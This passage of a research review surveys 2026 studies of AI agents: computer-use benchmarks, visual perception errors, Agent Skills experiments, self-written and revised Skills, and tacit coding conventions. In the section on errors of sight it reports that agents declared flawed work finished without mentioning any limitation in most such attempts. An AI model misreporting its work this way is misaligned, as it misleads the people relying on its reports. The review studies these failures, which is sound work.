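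*OpenComputer* (May 2026) found a similar trade-off. On 343 tasks that suited both interfaces, agents using the screen passed more often than Claude Code, which passed 67.2%, but Claude Code took 141 seconds per task while the others took 288 and 622. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that every command-line agent beat every screen-using agent on phones, but the 45 tasks were chosen to favour commands. Agents should probably be given both interfaces. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), an agent that had used only the screen solved 41 more of the 244 tasks when it was also given a command line.

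### Scores on computer-use tests

OSWorld, the best-known test of agents operating a desktop computer, consists of tasks that take a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version, and in August 2026 a Chinese company's agent scored 90.2%, as 赵 (2026) reports in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*.

Scores were much lower on its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), released in June with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks and scoring 54.8% with partial credit. In August, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported 73% for Sai, an agent from the company Simular, and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures may include partial credit, in which case they should be compared with June's 54.8%, not 20.6%.

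One task in *OSWorld 2.0* is to file an expense claim. The agent has to follow a written guideline, fill in an old-fashioned web form, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. Two of the documents also contradict each other, and the agent should ask the user about this before submitting.

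Agents failed at such tasks mainly because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They carried out single steps, such as clicks, well. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, found much the same in 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. About 15% of those verdicts were wrong. Among the genuine failures, poor planning and poor checking were more common than errors in carrying out an action or locating something on the screen.

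Agents often avoid using screens, so they may still be worse at it than these studies imply. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) points to a task in *OSWorld 2.0* where GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite. It read the website's source code, found the internal address that the site uses for bookings and sent the reservation there directly. Steelman Labs, which is developing models that operate screens, argues that clicking would be cheaper and more reliable if agents were good at it. The December results count against the claim about cost in ordinary office programs, where the agents were good at clicking and code was still cheaper. But the agents in that test already had the files, and working out how an unfamiliar website operates can take far more effort than filling in its form.

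### Product and process

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work, made a different criticism of harnesses built for software, which was that they prioritise the final product over the process of inquiry. A programmer who asks for a feature mostly wants working code, but a manager who asks why profits fell may learn more from the explanations an analyst rejected than from finished slides.

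This preference may instead come from training targets, not from the harness. Reinforcement learning often scores only the result of an attempt, so a model learns to produce a result whatever harness it runs in. If so, requiring the model to write notes on every rejected explanation would produce the notes but might not improve the inquiry behind them. Running the same model in both kinds of harness would help show whether the preference comes from training or the harness.

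Some benchmarks now score the steps as well as the result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on these subgoals, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The subgoal score measures whether an agent completed the expected steps, which is easier to define than whether it investigated a question well.

### Errors of sight

Most of the remaining mistakes in the December office test were reading errors. Five of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. Claude Opus 5.5 lost points only on two tasks that involved following a drawn line. The agents rarely noticed such errors. Artificial Analysis found that in 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

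*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) studies this weakness directly. Its 544 questions, published in November, are easy for people. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a group, a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, and the same five models passed 85.8% of the groups on average. Their mistakes must cluster on particular questions, because a model that was right 97% of the time and made mistakes at random would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time.

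Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so 73% is not the share of visual errors in ordinary work. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so the best models may make fewer mistakes than a typical person, though different ones. The models had no code tools, and an agent that could use code to enlarge part of a picture might do better.

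Missing expertise can't explain errors like these, because the questions need no professional knowledge. An accounting manual wouldn't help an agent that misreads $1,680 as $1,860. A lack of reasoning doesn't explain them well either, because the model reasons from what it took from the picture. If it saw three mugs instead of four, further reasoning still starts from three, even if every step is correct. Reasoning can sometimes reveal such an error, for example when the lines of an invoice don't add up to its total, but only if the picture contains a second clue that the model has read correctly.

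The distinction is less clear when a task requires looking at a picture in a planned order. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested this with tasks such as counting the separate regions in an image. People averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 had the best score of any model, 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, though it is much better at reasoning and coding than these results suggest. Deciding where to look next is arguably a kind of reasoning, so some of these failures may not be purely visual.

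Newer models still have this problem. In November, *HumanSightBench* (2026) reported best scores of 45.3% for recognising text in its images and 50.0% for visual reasoning. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on more of the 21 abilities tested than any other model, but was worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. These weaknesses matter little for spreadsheets but are serious in design, where agents still failed most Remote Labor Index projects in the summer.

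Trouble reading screens and clicking accurately therefore explains much less of the gap in office work than it did in 2025, when METR found agents far worse at using screens than at software tasks. It also can't explain low scores in law, where most of the material is already text.

### Systems and people the agent cannot reach

Benchmarks are set up to give an agent access to what it needs. *OSWorld 2.0* runs its own copies of 31 web services, partly because real sites change their layout and block automated visitors. Some tools are still unavailable, even in tests. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 wouldn't run on the Linux desktop in one of the Remote Labor Index harnesses, so agents had to use less capable substitutes.

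In a real company, the agent correcting the invoice may have no account in the accounting program, or one that lets it view records but not change them. To protect against fraud, many companies also require one person to enter an invoice and another to approve the payment, and giving an agent both permissions would remove that protection. If the supplier disputes the amount, someone may have to phone them, and the agent can learn what they agreed only if somebody writes it down.

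Giving an agent access to code is less risky than letting it make payments. The agent can work on a copy of the project, and a programmer can inspect the changes before accepting them. A payment to the wrong supplier is harder to reverse. A cautious company might reasonably let agents edit its code long before it let them make payments, even if it thought they were equally good at both.

A lack of access can look like a lack of expertise. An agent may break a company's $5,000 expense rule because the only written version is in an email to the finance director, which the agent can't read. With permission to search that mailbox, the agent could find the rule without any new training, but the company would have to be willing to let it read the rest of the director's mail.

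## What happens when agents are given written expertise

If agents in other fields mainly lack expertise, written expertise should help them considerably, and it should help coding agents least. Researchers tested this repeatedly in 2026, mostly with Agent Skills, the format that Zhang and Murag recommend. On the best-known test, carefully chosen Skills raised the average pass rate from about a third to a half. But the differences in gains between fields only roughly matched the prediction, and Skills chosen less carefully often made no difference.

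### How an Agent Skill works

Every Skill folder has a file of instructions called SKILL.md, and may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. For the company that pays for a year's insurance in October, a Skill for prepaid expenses might have this SKILL.md:

```
---
name: prepaid-expenses
description: Use when closing the books, to find payments that
  run past the closing date and split them between periods.
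---
1. List this year's payments for insurance, rent, licences and
   other services.
2. Open each invoice and find the dates it covers.
3. If the payment is under $5,000, leave it in expenses, unless
   references/subsidiaries.md lists an exception.
4. Otherwise run scripts/schedule.py with the amount and dates.
5. Post the entry. Check that the prepaid balance equals the
   total of all unexpired cover.
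```

An agent doesn't read all of this at the start of a job. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, describe how a Skill loads in three stages. If someone asks the agent to prepare the December accounts, the stages might go like this:

1. The harness has already put the name and description of every installed Skill in the prompt, but nothing else from them. The model matches the description of prepaid-expenses to the job.
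2. The model asks to read SKILL.md, and the harness adds the instructions to the prompt. The agent follows them and finds the $12,000 insurance payment.
3. The agent opens the other files only when it needs them. It runs the script, which returns a charge of $1,000 a month and a prepaid balance of $9,000. When it reaches a $3,200 licence that a subsidiary bought, it opens the list of exceptions.

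Loading Skills in stages saves space in the prompt. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the median SKILL.md among about 767,000 public Skills was about 1,200 tokens long. Without staged loading, an agent with 100 Skills of that length would begin every job with about 120,000 tokens of instructions, nearly all of them irrelevant.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill more formally, as having a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a rule for when to stop, and an interface through which an agent can call it. In the example, these are roughly the description, the numbered steps, the final check on the balance and the Skill's name. Skills differ from tools, which perform one fixed operation, and from plans, which an agent normally makes for a single job and then discards.

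### Matched runs with and without Skills

SkillsBench is the most direct test of whether Skills help. Its later version has 87 tasks in eight fields. Li and colleagues estimate that 53 of them would take a human specialist one to four hours, and 28 would take longer. They ran every task with and without its Skills, keeping the model, harness and files the same, and used automated tests to decide whether each attempt passed. With 18 combinations of model and harness, and three attempts at each task in each condition, they made 9,396 attempts in all.

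The Skills were not supposed to contain the answers. Contributors took them from public collections or their own earlier work, and an automated check screened them for task-specific file names, numbers and commands. The task instructions did not specify which Skill to use.

The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without Skills to 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 67.3%, in the open-source harness OpenHands. The strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were available by June 2026, and developers have since released better ones.

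An earlier version of SkillsBench, from February, had 86 tasks in 11 fields and only seven combinations of model and harness. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou et al., 2026) reports that gains on that version ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. Those figures are not comparable with the later ones, because the tasks, fields and models all changed. The later version has no separate category for healthcare.

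### Which fields gained most

The table gives the later results by field. The last column is the normalised gain, which is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. In natural science, for example, agents without Skills failed 58.0% of the time. Skills reduced that by 28.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of about half.

| Field | Tasks | Without Skills | With Skills | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
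|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 50% |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 21% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 18% |
| Office and white-collar work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 19% |
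| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 18% |

Software and mathematics gained the least from written expertise, measured in percentage points. The expertise argument predicts this, since the models learned more about these two fields in training than about most others. Li and colleagues interpret the pattern the same way.

The normalised gains support the argument less. Skills closed about half of the remaining gap in natural science, but only about a fifth in office work, software and finance. If agents had expertise in software but lacked it in finance, Skills should have helped much more in finance than in software. Even with Skills, two thirds of the finance attempts failed.

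The finance Skills may have left out something important, since a Skill contains only what its author thought to write down, or the agents may have applied them badly. The difference may also be noise, because each field has so few tasks. For example, one software task, which involves replaying requests to a language model's cache, went from 1.9% to 94.4%. Because there are only 16 software tasks, that one accounts for 5.8 points of the field's average gain of 11.6. The other 15 gained an average of only 6.2 points.

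### What the Skills supplied

In some of the tasks with large gains, the Skill supplied the kind of practical knowledge that gives the tax professional an advantage over the genius. One task was to identify flood risks from river flow records. Agents without the Skill picked simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution. The Skill specified the US Geological Survey's standard distribution, Log-Pearson Type III, and included instructions for calculating it. Agents passed 1.9% of the time without the Skill and 68.5% of the time with it.

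Another task is to analyse a hedge fund's holdings using its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. No agent succeeded without the Skill, because they either couldn't find the right filings or misread their format. With the Skill, which explained where the filings are, how they are laid out and how to compare one quarter with the next, agents passed 68.5% of the time.

All of this information is public. The models had probably read about Log-Pearson Type III, and might have named it if someone had asked which distribution hydrologists use. If so, the Skill directed the agent to knowledge it already had. A developer might fix an agent's failure to use what it knows with more practice on realistic tasks, but only new information can fix a lack of knowledge.

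Skills also supply things other than knowledge. Li and colleagues found that in the ten tasks with the largest gains, the most useful Skills often included a working script with sensible settings, which an agent can run instead of carrying out the procedure itself. Some Skills also gave the exact file format that the tests checked. Knowing the format can be professional knowledge, since a regulator may reject a filing in the wrong format, but it can also be knowledge of what the tests check.

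The experiment also had no control in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement might come from a longer prompt. That seems unlikely for the flood task, where the missing information is easy to identify, but prompt length may matter for tasks with smaller gains.

### How the choice of tasks affects the average

The benchmark includes only 87 of the 400 tasks submitted. Li and colleagues rejected tasks where their trials showed no difference between agents with and without Skills. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare Skills, but it means the 16.6-point average gain comes from tasks where a Skill had already made a difference in trials. If a third of an office's tasks were like these and Skills did nothing for the rest, the average gain there would be about 5.5 points.

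The task selection also makes it harder to compare fields. Reviewers would have rejected any software task that agents could already do easily because of their training, so the remaining tasks are ones where the models lacked something, as they did in the other fields. Without Skills, agents on SkillsBench did no better at software tasks (37.6% passed) than at office tasks (40.5%). It is therefore unsurprising that Skills closed a similar share of the gap in software as in other fields.

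The Skills in the benchmark were also unusually good. Li and colleagues scored Skills on a 12-point scale for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. The benchmark's Skills averaged 10.1, compared with 6.2 for public Skills.

Choosing a better model made a larger difference than adding Skills. Among the 15 models that ran in OpenHands, pass rates without Skills ranged from 16.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 51.5% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 without Skills did better than eight of the other 14 models did with Skills. However, GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, passed 32.7% without Skills and 58.4% with them, so a weaker model with the right instructions could beat the strongest model without them. The range in pass rates doesn't measure general ability alone, because the models also learned different things in training.

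Overlooked Skills account for only a minority of the remaining failures. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened at least one of the task's Skills in 99.2% of attempts but still failed a third of the time. In about 88% of all failures with Skills, the agent's work failed the tests, and in only 3% the agent ran out of time. Finding the Skill did matter for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands opened one in only 54% of attempts, and it passed 68.7% of those, compared with 52.8% of all its attempts.

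### When a Skill makes the work worse

On 13 of the 87 tasks, the average pass rate was lower with Skills, by at most 7.4 points, but averages across 18 combinations can hide larger effects. In a study published in October 2026, Cheng and colleagues ran the same tasks with three models in three harnesses. All nine combinations improved overall with Skills, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, but on 32 of the 87 tasks the same Skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

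One of these tasks is to schedule blocks of exams. The Skills recommend integer programming, which finds the best timetable by solving a large set of equations and constraints. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three attempts without the Skills, in at least one case by starting from a rough timetable and improving it step by step. With the Skills, it ran out of time in all three. In one attempt it set up the equations incorrectly, corrected them, and spent the remaining time debugging the search. GPT-5.5 passed every time with the same Skills. When its own solver stopped early in one attempt, it switched to a simpler method that the task allowed.

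An experienced scheduler would probably know when to give up on the elaborate method, but the Skill's author hadn't written that down. Li and colleagues found the same problem in several of the tasks with losses, where the Skill described one correct procedure but not when to use a simpler one. As Polanyi observed, instructions work only as far as the pupil fills in what they omit, and GPT-5.5 was better at doing that.

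In SkillsBench, the tasks with the most written instruction gained the least. The five tasks with the longest Skills gained only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 and 21.5 for tasks with short and medium-length Skills. Tasks with four or more Skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for those with fewer. Because the comparisons are between different tasks, those with long instructions may simply have been harder to help with. The results still fit Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate that each further rule given to a program would help less than the one before.

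Cheng and colleagues also tested Skills that a user might find in a public marketplace. For each of the 23 tasks that came with a single Skill, a language model picked the most relevant of about 37,600 public Skills. In Codex, GPT-5.5 passed 36.2% of these tasks without a Skill, 42.0% with the marketplace Skill and 49.3% with the benchmark's own Skill. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model running in a different harness, did slightly worse with the marketplace Skill than with none.

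The Skill most relevant to a task was not always the most useful. In one task, the agent had to clean up a table of laboratory results in mixed units. The Skill ranked most relevant converted medical units, but only if the agent already knew which unit each number was in, and working that out was much of the job. The second-ranked Skill explained how to detect a wrong unit from a medically implausible value. When Cheng and colleagues instead ranked Skills by how many of a task's required operations they covered, agents using the top-ranked Skill scored 4 to 6 points higher.

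The size of the gains is also less certain than the averages suggest. In Li and colleagues' runs, Skills raised GPT-5.5 in Codex by 19.7 points to 66.5%. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, on nominally the same 87 tasks, Skills raised it by 11.9 points to 54.0%. Different settings, such as how long the model reasons, may explain the difference.

### Public Skills for programming

SkillsBench begins with tasks and keeps the ones where Skills matter. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead begins with 98 public Skills for software engineering and measures whatever effect they have. For each Skill, a language model wrote ten requirements that should make use of it in a real project, and tests for each requirement. Agents then attempted every requirement with and without the Skill, in four combinations of model and harness. The version revised in autumn 2026 includes 3,920 pairs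 of attempts.

The average share of tests passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of about 1.5%. Four Skills produced statistically significant improvements, two did harm, and the other 92 had no detectable effect. Ten requirements per Skill are too few to detect a modest effect reliably, so some of the 92 may help a little. But the small average gain makes it unlikely that the test missed large benefits.

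The most helpful Skill covered Viper, a library that programs use to read their settings. With the Skill, agents used the library in all 40 attempts. Without it, they used the library in only 20 and wrote their own code in the rest. That code often passed the agents' own tests but failed the official ones. The Skill raised the share of tests passed from 59.6% to 77.3%.

A Skill for testing web software helped for a different reason. It supplied expertise that GPT-5.4-mini in Codex lacked, and raised its score by 41 points. Without the Skill, that agent usually submitted its code without installing the software needed to run the project's tests. The other three combinations nearly always installed that software anyway, so the Skill repeated what they already did and had no consistent effect on them.

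Some Skills did harm by being too specific. One contained templates for automating a project's tests, including the folder where such files normally belong, but the task named a different folder. In one combination, the agent used the template's folder, and its score on that task fell from 100% to 12.5%. A human expert would usually notice that the task's instructions override normal practice. The company with the $5,000 rule could have the same problem if an agent followed a standard accounting Skill that contradicted the company's policy.

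These results fit the claim that models already learned publicly available programming expertise in training. Even the fairly small models in this test, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, gained almost nothing from being given more of it. But the results also fit the explanation that most public Skills are not very good. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same experiment on an unselected set of accounting or legal Skills.

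*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev et al., June 2026) tested 22 Skills on 382 workplace tasks from six roles in technology companies, including software engineers, data scientists and project managers. In the simplest test, the model had the Skill in its prompt, no tools, and one attempt at each task. The share of tasks it fully passed rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points, even counting only the better of two versions of each Skill. Data scientists' tasks gained more than software engineers' tasks, as the expertise argument predicts, but the gains were far below those in SkillsBench.

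Belikova and colleagues also found that improving a Skill for one role could hurt performance in another. A Skill for handling PDFs, revised using project managers' tasks, raised scores on those tasks by 11.7 points, and one revised for data scientists raised theirs by 6.2. When the researchers swapped the two, scores fell by 5 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly wanted summaries for executives, while data scientists wanted to extract the data. Feigenbaum's remark that expertise hardly transfers between specialities seems to hold even for reading PDFs.

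### Skills that agents write for themselves

A model that has read millions of manuals might be able to write its own Skills. If it could, agents would need better preparation rather than outside expertise. Li and colleagues tested this with three combinations of model and harness. They told one agent to write Skills for a task without solving it, then had a fresh agent attempt the task with only those Skills.

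| Model and harness | No Skills | Self-written Skills | Human-curated Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate by 8 to 12 points. Jiang and colleagues report that such Skills lowered it by 1.3 points on average in the February version of SkillsBench, which used different tasks and models.

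To find out why, Li and colleagues examined some of the attempts. In Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of the 12 attempts they checked never mentioned the new Skills. In Claude Code, the two agents worked one after the other in the same session, and writing the Skills sometimes used up the effort needed for the task. In one case, the first agent produced a correct 3D file but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task, and the final attempt contained no solution.

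When an agent did use a self-written Skill, it could repeat a mistake that the Skill presented as fact. In a task to calculate the mass of a scanned object, the first agent wrote in its Skill that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. The second agent ran the script without checking, and its answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written Skill warned against that assumption. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the task was more ambiguous than this result suggests.

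The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about what models know than it appears from the table. A Skill that an agent never opens can't lower its score, so the fall in Codex and Gemini CLI remains partly unexplained. Missing attempts could explain at most about 1 to 3 points of it, even if they all counted as failures.

Later experiments that avoided some of these problems found effects close to zero. In Belikova and colleagues' test, where the Skill was already in the prompt, versions written by a language model often beat the handcrafted ones, although neither helped much. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used five methods to have models extract Skills from whole software projects or long documents. A separate model then attempted 187 tasks with and without these Skills. Without them, it solved 13.8% of the tasks based on software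 projects and 23.4% of those based on documents within three attempts. With them, the averages for the five methods ranged from 10.8 to 14.4% on the software tasks and from 21.4 to 25.0% on the document tasks.

In that study, the source material contained the knowledge, and the researchers had checked that each task could be solved with a Skill refined through repeated testing. The models evidently had trouble turning what they read into a usable procedure. MiniMax-2.5, which attempted the tasks, was also fairly weak, and a stronger model might have used the same Skills better.

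### Revising a Skill after each failure

In November 2026, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, found much better results when an agent could revise its Skill after seeing it fail. Their system, SkillPlumber, works through a cycle:

1. The model writes a Skill before attempting the task, and a fresh agent attempts the task with it.
2. If the attempt fails, a second agent labels each instruction in the Skill as followed, not followed or not relevant in that attempt. It doesn't know whether the attempt passed.
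3. A third agent reads the labels, the record of the attempt and the verifier's feedback. It decides whether an instruction was wrong, unclear or missing, and revises the Skill. It can't see the tests or the expected answers.
4. A fresh agent tries again with the new version. The cycle stops after a success or five revisions.

The labels separate two kinds of failure. An agent might fail to convert a sum into dollars because the Skill lacked the instruction, or because the agent read the instruction and decided it didn't apply. Fixing the first requires adding the instruction to the Skill, while fixing the second may require only clearer wording.

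The table shows how many of the 87 SkillsBench tasks each model solved. The fourth column is a control in which the agent got five more attempts with its original Skill.

| Model and harness | No Skill | First self-written Skill | Same Skill, at least one success in five more attempts | Up to five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 39 | 35 | 48 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32 | 34 | 44 | 54 |
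| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenHands | 35 | 30 | 45 | 54 |

The first self-written Skills again made little difference or did slight harm. Revision then added 20 to 24 tasks. Judging by the control, 10 to 15 of those would have come from simply trying again, and the other 9 to 11 came from the better Skills.

Tan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with the final revised Skills three more times on the 52 tasks it had first failed. It passed 22 on average, compared with 7 using the original Skills. The revised Skills also helped other models. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each solved 9 of these tasks with their own first Skills, but 17 and 18 with the ones GPT-5.5 had revised.

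A model can write a good Skill if it can try the task repeatedly and find out whether it succeeded. With revision, GPT-5.5 solved 59 of 87 tasks (68%), counting a task as solved if any of up to six attempts passed. This isn't directly comparable to the 66.5% it reached with human-curated Skills in Li and colleagues' runs, which weren't scored that way.

The result only partly reverses the earlier finding. Tan and colleagues revised and tested each Skill on the same task, so they didn't measure whether it would work on next month's version of the job. The method also needs a verifier, which an accountant's office usually doesn't have.

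### Failing to use what is in the prompt

Skills can help only if agents apply what they read. In June 2026, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues tested whether they do in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, using about 500 public Skills, 1,000 tasks and 19 combinations of model and harness. The researchers work for Tessl, which runs a registry of Skills. A language model wrote tasks, mostly in programming, based on each Skill, and a judge scored whether agents followed the Skill's instructions. One task required the agent to replace outdated commands in a script with the exact new commands listed in the Skill.

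Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 out of 100 for following the instructions in the Skill, and the much cheaper GLM 5.1 scored 85.0. Several other models, including Kimi K2.6, scored between 57 and 60. Some agents therefore followed the same Skill much more closely than others, and even the best missed part of it. The scores don't measure whether following the Skill improved the work.

*CL-bench* (2026) tests the same ability without Skills. Its tasks require knowledge that models couldn't have learned in training, such as an unfamiliar set of rules or a new procedure, and the prompt contains all of it. The best model in February, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks.

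The low score somewhat exaggerates the problem. Tasks average about 17 criteria. If a model must meet all of them to solve a task, then one that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do much better.

The failures don't seem to come from missing information. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) checked whether the text given to the model contained the items of information needed for a correct answer. About 95.5% of the items were there, and 72% were stated outright. Only 0.4% couldn't be worked out from the text, and most of the rest were too short to judge. Yet twelve existing methods for helping models use long texts brought only limited gains over putting the whole text in the prompt.

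*CLBench-V* (2026), a related test that includes charts, scanned pages and other images, distinguishes three ways a model can fail. The model may not find the relevant passage, as would happen if an agent overlooked the list of exceptions to the $5,000 rule. It may find the passage but use it wrongly, for example by applying the exception to the wrong subsidiary. Or it may not learn a new concept well enough to apply it to a different case. This would happen if the list explained only why the auditors had objected, and the agent couldn't work out whether a new kind of payment raised the same objection.

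A better-organised Skill might prevent the first two mistakes. The third is harder to attribute to a lack of expertise, because the agent has the relevant knowledge but can't extend it. It would count as a lack of intelligence under Chollet's definition, which treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

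## Where coding agents fail for lack of unwritten knowledge

Programmers don't write down everything they know. A project may depend on a convention missing from its documentation, or on a decision two colleagues made over the phone. If coding agents do well because they learned the public expertise of programming in training, they should do worse on software jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge. These jobs are a fairer test of the expertise argument than a comparison between coding and accounting, because the agent still works with code, commands and tests.

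### Experienced developers in 2025

METR found an early sign of the problem in 2025, when it timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI tools on each task. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. The likely reasons METR listed include the developers' deep familiarity with their projects and the AI's lack of the unwritten context they relied on.

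That result is now out of date, since the developers mostly used models from late 2024 and early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial that began in August 2025. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR suspected that AI saved more time than this, because some developers refused to work without it or held back the tasks they most wanted it for. Both trials measured people working with AI, so they don't show how much worse an agent working alone performs for lack of context.

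### Instruction files

To supply the missing context, many software projects now include a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the prompt at the start of every job. More than 60,000 public projects on GitHub had such a file by early 2026, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested several coding agents on SWE-bench and on a new set of real tasks from projects whose developers use these files. The agents followed the instructions well and did more testing and exploring as a result, but the files did not significantly improve their success.

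*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared loading the whole context file at the start with pointing the agent to relevant pages. An August review, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), classes the results of both studies as null or conflicting. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their instruction files to keep unnecessary text out of the prompt.

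How much this counts against the expertise argument depends on what the files contain. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) cites an analysis of 2,303 instruction files, most of which covered implementation details, the project's architecture and how to build the software. An agent can discover much of this by reading the code and trying commands, so the file may save it a search without giving it new information. Developers wrote much less about security and performance requirements, which are harder to infer from code. The files may also help in ways that a project's tests don't measure, such as getting an agent to format its changes as the maintainers prefer. The experiments therefore show that the usual instruction files add little, but not whether agents would benefit from knowledge that nobody has put in one.

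### Unwritten rules in the code

*PRAXIS*, from August 2026, tried to find that knowledge and supply it. It used KoCo-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent writes functions for real projects, mostly ones for building AI systems. The benchmark covers 25 projects and 11 software frameworks, whose conventions models are unlikely to have seen in training. The published percentages imply 131 tasks.

DeepSeek-V3.2, running in the OpenHands harness, passed all the tests on only 19.08% of these tasks. When the researchers gave it the source code of everything the correct function would need to call, the pass rate rose by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. They also had the agent explore the project and summarise what it learned about that code, but adding these summaries brought a relative improvement of only 4.8%.

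In one of the remaining failures, the agent had to write a function that sets up a document search system. The system converts passages of text and the user's question into lists of numbers, then looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This project puts every question into a fixed template before converting it, so the numbers won't match well unless the passages are put into the template too. The agent converted the passages without the template.

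The agent missed a second convention. Other parts of the program check a shared directory to find which language model to use. The agent's function didn't add its model there, so those parts would have used a default model. The agent's code ran without errors but failed every test.

*PRAXIS* calls rules like these tacit knowledge. Two engineers sorted a random sample of 75 that the system had extracted:

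- 34.7% were business rules, such as how a project calculates the reward in reinforcement learning.
- 24.0% were patterns for calling other pieces of software.
- 22.7% were unstated assumptions about what one part of a program passes to another.
- 14.7% were conventions for handling errors.
- The remaining 4.0% were mostly matters of style.

The system extracts them by making an agent practise on the project before it does any real work there.

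1. The system chooses existing functions that contain the project's own rules or connect to many other functions. It deletes the code inside each one, leaving its name and description. None of these functions are among those the benchmark asks for.
2. The agent rewrites each function. The system runs the new version and the original on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent has up to three rounds of revision, and the system then shows it the original if the results still don't match.
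3. The agent turns the differences into short notes. Each note records a rule, when it applies, the evidence for it and how reliable it seems.
4. The system attaches each note to the function it came from and to related functions. When an agent later opens or edits that code, the system adds the note to the prompt.

The last step matters because an agent that doesn't know about a convention has no reason to search for it. In the document search task, nothing in the agent's reasoning suggested that it thought anything was missing.

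With these notes, DeepSeek-V3.2's pass rate rose from 19.08% to 32.06%, or from 25 tasks to 42. The effect varied greatly between models.

| Harness and model | Without PRAXIS | With PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.08% | 32.06% |
| SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.96% | 35.12% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 16.03% | 42.75% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.6-Plus | 25.95% | 27.48% |

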